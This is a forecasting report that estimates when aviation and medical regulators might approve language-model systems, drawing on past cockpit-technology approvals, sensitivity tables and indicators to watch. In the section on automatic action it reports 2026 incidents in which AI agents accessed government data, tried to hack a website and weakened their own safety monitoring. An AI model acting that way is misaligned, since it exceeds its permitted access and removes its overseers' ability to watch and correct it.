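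The table may still be missing failures. In 1976, the FAA rejected three commercial collision warning systems in favor of the transponder design. Counting each as a cancellation after an assumed eight years would lower the chance of approval within 10 years to 39%. A company forecasting approval of its own product should count rejections like these. Someone forecasting when a regulator will approve any system of a given kind has less reason to, because pilots eventually got a collision warning system even though Honeywell's engineers failed to get theirs approved.

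**The cases are not independent.** One engineer's team produced both terrain warnings, three of the systems respond to windshear, and the FAA ended both cancelled programs in the same year. The 13 cases therefore carry less information than 13 unrelated ones would, which is another reason the intervals above are too narrow.

Shared causes are less of a problem for the rank rule. Kuchibhotla shows that outcomes can be exchangeable without being independent, for instance when one common influence affects all of them alike. If the FAA's caution adds five years to every wait, including the next one, it does not change the next wait's rank among them. The rule fails if the influence affects only some cases or disappears before the next one.

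**Old technologies are poor guides to language models.** The table shows no clear trend towards shorter waits, which would make those from the 1950s and 1970s too long to use today. The median wait is 9 years for the five approved aviation systems proposed before 1980 and 7.5 for the four proposed since. Two other systems from the later period, ACAS X and PilotEye, are still waiting. There are too few systems to rule out a trend.

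A language model also differs in kind from a radar or a lookup table. This could shorten the wait, because other industries are paying to develop the technology, as they did with the iPad, or lengthen it, because nobody can check all of a language model's possible answers. The past cases are better evidence about regulators, airlines and Congress than about engineering, and those institutions have changed less than the technology.

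### What happens when the cases change

The table shows the cumulative incidence recalculated with different sets of cases. A family is a group of systems that address the same hazard, such as the two terrain warnings.

| Cases used | Approved within 10 years | Approved within 20 years | Year the chance passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 aviation cases | 48% | 65% | 15 |
| Without TCAS | 52% | 71% | 10 |
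| Without the iPad | 44% | 63% | 15 |
| TCAS counted from 1981 | 57% | 74% | 10 |
| Cockpit warnings only (6 cases) | 56% | 56% | 9 |
| Oldest system in each family (9 cases) | 47% | 60% | 15 |
| Newest system in each family (9 cases) | 35% | 61% | 17 |
| Three rejected collision systems added | 39% | 52% | 17 |
| Five medical cases added | 45% | 58% | 15 |
| Approved aviation systems only (9 cases) | 67% | 89% | 9 |

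In every row except the last, the chance of approval is between 35% and 57% within 10 years and between 52% and 74% within 20 years. The last row leaves out every failure and every unfinished wait.

The date at which approval becomes more likely than not is much less stable. Removing TCAS shortens it from 15 years to 10, because the full set of cases reaches only 48% at year 10. The probability of approval by a given year is therefore a more robust forecast than a single expected date.

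Adding the medical cases changes the figures little because the two quick approvals and three very slow ones roughly offset each other. The combined figure therefore describes neither group well. Every 10-year figure in the table falls within the original interval of 24% to 74%, so the small number of cases creates more uncertainty than the choice among these sets.

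## Estimates for language models from December 2026

There is about a 40% chance that an aviation regulator will let a system containing an LLM recommend actions to airline crews by the end of 2035, and about a 70% chance by the end of 2045. Approval will probably come years earlier for an LLM that only searches the crew's manuals. There is only about a 10% chance that by 2045 a regulator will approve an LLM whose instructions crews must follow.

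The table gives original estimates, not published forecasts, for each role stage. Each starts from past cases and adds a judgement about how LLMs differ from them. Permission from any country's regulator counts in aviation, but only the FDA's counts in medicine.

| Role stage | Event that would count | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | | | | |
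| Background analysis | A regulator publicly accepts an LLM in an approved organization's safety work | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Information | An airline crew may use an LLM on a tablet in flight to find and display manual pages | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Recommendation | An air traffic agency uses an LLM to recommend actions to traffic managers or controllers | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Recommendation | A system containing an LLM may recommend actions to airline crews | 10% | 40% | 70% |
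| Recommendation | The same, and the LLM itself chooses the action | 3% | 15% | 45% |
| Binding advice | Procedures oblige airline crews to follow such a system | Under 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Automatic action | Such a system may act without waiting for a capable airline crew | Under 1% | 2% | 8% |
| **Medicine** | | | | |
| Recommendation | The FDA authorizes an LLM that itself writes findings or advice for clinicians | 75% | 93% | 98% |
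| Automatic action | The FDA authorizes an LLM that itself changes a treatment without a clinician approving each change | 15% | 40% | 70% |

The 2045 column is the least reliable, because 19 years of AI progress could change how people fly aircraft and how regulators work.

### Analysis and tablet search

No system in the case table stayed at the background stage, so this estimate depends mostly on current rules. An airline's safety office may not need permission. In September 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organization relies on the output without such a check, EASA wants evidence in proportion to the risk.

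*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about European drone safety rules, cites the passages it used and is meant to withhold an answer when the rules do not support one. A human assessor still makes the decision. The paper cites evaluations in which many wrong or incomplete answers came from failing to find the right passage. An assessor who checks only the cited passages would miss that error, so independent verification requires a separate search.

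There is a 10% chance of no public acceptance by 2030, mostly because organizations may use LLMs this way without a regulator ever announcing that it accepts the practice.

A tablet that finds manual pages can be compared with three earlier tablet permissions, which took about one year for the iPad, three years for documents on portable computers and 15 years for the moving map. The same waits, counted from the first cockpit prototype in March 2024, would put permission in 2025, 2027 or 2039.

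An LLM that displays the original page is more like the document reader than the moving map. Any airline can apply for its own fleet, and one permission anywhere would be enough. The estimate is therefore 55% by 2030. It is no higher because the model might display the page for the wrong failure, and a regulator may doubt that such an error would have only a minor effect.

### Recommendations to controllers and crews

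The closest precedents for a controllers' tool are systems that the FAA bought for its own use. The ground windshear sensors took 2 years to enter use and the Doppler radar took 17, while the FAA cancelled the Advanced Automation System after 11. One of the three (33%) was in use within 10 years and two (67%) within 20. Adding SMART, the FAA's new traffic-planning tool, raises those shares to 50% and 75%.

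The estimates are higher, at 70% by 2035 and 90% by 2045. The radar and the Advanced Automation System were large construction projects, while an LLM could be added to SMART as a feature. Planning advice is also much more likely than advice on keeping two aircraft apart. The president of the controllers' union said "Humans will separate airplanes" in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, and Travel Tomorrow reports that the transportation secretary has ruled out replacing controllers with AI.

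For airline crews, the full record of 13 aviation systems is the best starting point. Cockpit LLMs remain unapproved 2.7 years after the first prototype. In the record, 15% of systems had gained approval by that age, so the calculation should use only the other 85%. By the end of 2035, nearly 12 years will have passed since the first LLM prototype. Past systems had a 48% approval rate by that age, so the chance of LLM approval by the end of 2035 is (48 − 15) / 85, or 39%. The same method gives 18% by the end of 2030 and 59% by the end of 2045.

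Counting past waits from the prototype gives higher figures. Four systems with known dates were still unapproved 2.7 years after their prototypes. ADS-B got approval after 6 years, the Doppler radar after 10 and TCAS after 14, while the FAA cancelled the Microwave Landing System after 16. These four cases give chances of 25%, 50% and 75%. Those figures are probably too high because they leave out ACAS X and PilotEye, which are still waiting but have no usable prototype date.

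The estimate for 2030 is 10%, lower than either calculation, because the pending European rule and the first industry standard both leave out generative models, and no developer seems to have announced an application for approval of an LLM that advises airline crews. The 2035 estimate is near the bottom of the historical range for the same reasons. By 2045 those obstacles should matter less and the models should be far better, so the 2045 estimate is in the upper half of its range.

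### Binding advice and automatic action

Based on TCAS, the only precedent with a clear date, we estimate a 50% chance that the next system becomes binding within 16 years of approval. In the calculation below, we assume that this chance rises evenly over the 16 years, and we use the estimates for crew recommendations.

| Approval of recommendations | Chance | Years left to 2045 | Chance of becoming binding | Product |
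|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | About 16 | 50% | 5% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 30% | About 12.5 | 39% | 12% |
| 2036 to 2045 | 30% | About 5 | 16% | 5% |

The products add up to about 21% before rounding. The final estimate is half that, because TCAS became binding for a reason that doesn't apply to an LLM advising one crew about its own aircraft. With TCAS, two crews had to carry out opposite maneuvers within seconds.

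Automatic action came 22 years after TCAS was approved. Using that interval in the same calculation gives 16% by 2045. The estimate is half that, 8%, because of how AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software) behaved in 2026. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

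A regulator could reasonably ask whether a cockpit model told to "sort out the fuel imbalance" might open a valve the crew wanted closed. The incidents matter much less for a system that only recommends actions. Engineers can give such a system a one-way connection, so that it receives aircraft data but cannot send commands, though it could still give the crew misleading information.

The exception is an aircraft with no pilot able to fly it. Garmin's Autoland got full authority in that situation without an advisory stage. There is perhaps a 20% chance that an LLM will handle Autoland's conversation with air traffic controllers by 2045.

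### Medicine

By December 2026, patients could talk to an LLM in UpDoc, but conventional software very probably calculated the insulin dose. The next step in the United States would be a device in which the LLM itself writes a finding or a recommendation.

Four tools of roughly this kind have FDA breakthrough designations. If each had the 16% success rate of past designated devices, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.84⁴, or 50%. That is too low, because many of the other 84% of past devices are still in development and companies without a designation can also apply. The estimate is therefore 75% by 2030.

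The past cases for an LLM that changes treatment by itself are UpDoc, which took two years, and the retinopathy system IDx-DR, which took 22. Counted from January 2024, these durations give a range from 2026 to 2046. The estimate of 40% by 2035 takes into account the FDA's willingness to accept a known error rate, but also its requirement that UpDoc always give the same dose for the same inputs. Medicine has no clear equivalent of binding advice, so the table leaves it out.

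### Regulators' own timetables

EASA's 2023 roadmap is a poor check on these estimates, because its approval dates came from the industry and cover all kinds of AI. Its 2035 forecast for systems that act under human supervision includes software that resolves traffic conflicts, so it could come true even if no LLM is approved.

The industry apparently missed the forecast of a first approval in 2025, though that date had still looked achievable quite late. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois reported that EASA's AI program manager said the agency now had a framework for certifying a Level 1 AI system in 2025. AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that the FAA's roadmap gives no adoption dates, so the two agencies' timelines can't be compared.

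Forecasts for SMART were much more accurate. Guisbond (2026) reported in April that SMART could be operational in some form later in the year. An FAA adviser then said it could have its first demonstration in September, and in June the FAA promised initial operations in the fall. It entered use on September 21. This is only one case, but it suggests that an agency's forecast of when it will start using a system it has bought is more reliable than an industry's forecast of when a system will be certified.

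### The case for decades

Safety evidence, technical standards and international agreement all take time, and better models do not remove the need for any of them.

If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that an adviser gives dangerous advice in fewer than one emergency in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 independent test emergencies without a dangerous answer. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of simulated flight. Computers could run the simulations in parallel, but someone would have to judge 300,000 answers, many of them to problems on which experienced captains would disagree.

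The first standard for machine learning will also have taken about seven years, even if it appears by the end of 2026. If an edition for LLMs takes as long, it will appear around the end of 2033. PilotEye, a simpler system, is still unapproved five years after its application. If the application for a cockpit LLM started then and took as long, approval would come at the end of 2038 at the earliest.

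Pilots may also resist lower standards for AI. The European pilots' association told Halldale that calling a system "AI" does not justify accepting less control over it or less understanding of it. EASA likewise told the authorities in September that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

This argument is strong for an LLM that chooses the action itself, but weaker for other uses. The steps can overlap, since PilotEye's developers applied before the standard existed. A system that advises one crew does not need the worldwide coordination that TCAS needed. A regulator could also limit approval to advice on a few well-understood failures, and this would require far fewer tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics predicts that manufacturers will begin with narrow uses that engineers can thoroughly verify.

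### The case for a few years

AI is improving faster than any technology in the record did. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours.

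That could matter in a cockpit, as a rough calculation shows. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, a 27-hour horizon would mean failing about one ten-minute task in 230. Failures would have to become about 430 times rarer to reach one in 100,000. That would take nearly nine doublings of the horizon, or 32 months, until the middle of 2029.

The assumption behind this is very generous, because models do not fail at a constant rate and the tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing an airport for a damaged aircraft also depends partly on judgement. Even if a model reached one failure in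 100,000 by 2029, its developer would still have to demonstrate it.

Progress may also speed up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that a METR study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders will find this hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

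Even if AI had made the invention of TCAS instant, disagreement and testing would still have taken 10 to 17 years. The same delay, counted from March 2024, would put the approval of a cockpit LLM between 2034 and 2041.

**AI-written proofs.** AI might also shorten the testing. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that a model that invents things can still do this well because a small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects the bad ones, so the model has to try again.

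Proofs that are easy to produce could make the conventional software around a cockpit LLM much easier to certify, but they would do much less to show that the LLM's advice is correct. A program proven never to crash from a memory error could still tell the crew to shut down the left engine when the right one is on fire. To prove the advice correct, engineers would first need a precise definition of correct advice for every situation. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing such specifications is now the bottleneck, because a proof covers only its own specification and model of the software. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

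Proving facts about the neural network directly is even harder. Christensen and colleagues describe an early tool that proved ten safety properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with network size, and language models are far larger than those networks.

**Political support.** The head of the FAA led the SMART project, and the agency took it nationwide despite objections from Congress. American and European regulators are also cooperating more closely. Their leaders will regularly review certification routes and cockpit automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). Such support could well bring forward a decision that an agency can make alone, but it would do less for certification, where a company has to supply the evidence.

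Bianco argues in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the FAA settled the matter years ago by approving ACAS X, which he describes as operational on commercial aircraft. But the airliner version still had no certified unit in early 2026, and ACAS X is a poor precedent for an LLM because it relies on a table that can be checked.

The argument that approval will take only a few years is convincing for analysis and planning tools, and fairly good for tablets. For advice to crews, it justifies a higher estimate for 2045, but it doesn't outweigh the lack of rules before 2030.

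### The case for a conventional core

A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by letting the LLM handle only the conversation. In a cockpit, it might work like this:

1. The pilot describes the problem aloud, and the LLM turns the words into a structured request.
2. Conventional software compares the request with the aircraft's own warnings and selects an approved checklist.
3. The system displays the checklist word for word, and the LLM answers questions about it.
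4. A separate program blocks any answer that contains an action missing from the checklist.

Suppose the LLM misunderstands one request in 1,000 and the comparison in step 2 catches 99% of those errors. The wrong checklist would then appear once in 100,000 requests. The regulator would need evidence for the two modest rates instead of direct evidence for the one-in-100,000 rate. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the comparison works as well on misunderstood requests as it did in testing. That condition would fail if, for example, one faulty sensor misled both the pilot and the software.

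The Christensen team's corrected neural network for collision avoidance relies on a similar check, which works because engineers already have the right answer for every listed situation. An approved checklist also gives a cockpit developer right answers, but only for the failures it covers.

That is also the main weakness of this design, because crews most need help when several failures combine and no checklist fits, and the core then has nothing to select. The pilots who tried the LeRAAT prototype particularly valued its help with diversions. Conventional software could rank airports by distance, weather and runway length, so a core could support diversions too, but each such function would need its own rules and tests.

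Even so, this seems the most likely form for a first approval, as it was for UpDoc. The table of estimates therefore has two rows for crew recommendations. A system containing an LLM has a 40% chance of approval by 2035, compared with 15% for an LLM that chooses the action itself. A developer could later let the model make more of the decision, though the wait for moving maps on tablets suggests that a regulator may assess each extension afresh.

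### An accident in each direction

The 40% estimate already allows for accidents that could raise or lower it. The two below are invented.

Suppose that in 2030 an airliner loses several systems at once, and its crew works through the wrong checklist and crashes. A cockpit LLM with a conventional core is already in certification trials, and investigators replaying the flight find that the LLM would have displayed the right checklist four minutes before impact. The FAA might then speed up certification, as it did for the improved terrain warning system after the Cali crash. But that is the only clear precedent, so the chance of approval by 2035 should rise only to about 55%.

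Suppose that in 2029 an airline crew asks a tablet application about an engine vibration. The airline has permission to use the application only for finding manual pages, but a software update allows it to generate its own answers. The answer includes a made-up step, the crew shuts down the healthy engine, and the aircraft crashes. Regulators remove generative software from cockpits while they investigate. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, and the law that followed its crashes also affected other new airliners. After an accident like this, the chance of approval by 2035 should fall to about 20%.

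If an accident like the first has a 20% chance of happening in time, and one like the second 15%, the overall estimate is

0.20 × 55% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.65 × 40% = 40%

where the last term covers the 65% chance that neither happens. These inputs are guesses, but they show that the possibility of an accident is no reason by itself to move the forecast. The harmful accident also depends on tablets being in use first. An early tablet approval is therefore good news for cockpit LLMs overall, but it exposes them to a failure that could set back the later stages.

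### Signs to watch

Several scheduled events should change these estimates. The standards committee's target for its first machine learning standard is December 31, 2026, and EASA planned its second AI proposal for the same year, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA has also been preparing a public survey for 2026. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reports that the survey will ask whether people accept AI that makes recommendations or even decisions, and whether a human operator must always be able to intervene.

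The changes in the table are judgements. They should not simply be added together, because an agency that does one of these things is more likely to do the others.

| Date | Sign | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | The machine learning standard or EASA's second proposal is still unpublished | Crew recommendations by 2035: from 40% to 35% |
| September 2027 | After SMART's first year, the FAA publishes its safety assessment and the share of recommendations that staff rejected | LLM advice to traffic managers or controllers by 2030: from 45% to 55% |
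| End of 2027 | Most people in EASA's survey reject AI that makes decisions, even with a human able to intervene | Automatic action by 2045: from 8% to 5% |
| End of 2028 | No airline has announced permission to use an LLM on a cockpit tablet | Tablet information by 2030: from 55% to 35% |
| End of 2028 | EASA has proposed a rule that covers LLMs | Crew recommendations by 2035: from 40% to 50% |
| End of 2028 | The FAA or EASA has published special conditions for a particular cockpit LLM | Crew recommendations by 2035: from 40% to 60% |
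| End of 2028 | The FDA has not authorized any device in which an LLM writes the findings or advice | Medical recommendations by 2030: from 75% to 50% |
| End of 2030 | No developer has announced an application for an LLM that advises airline crews | Crew recommendations by 2035: from 40% to 20% |
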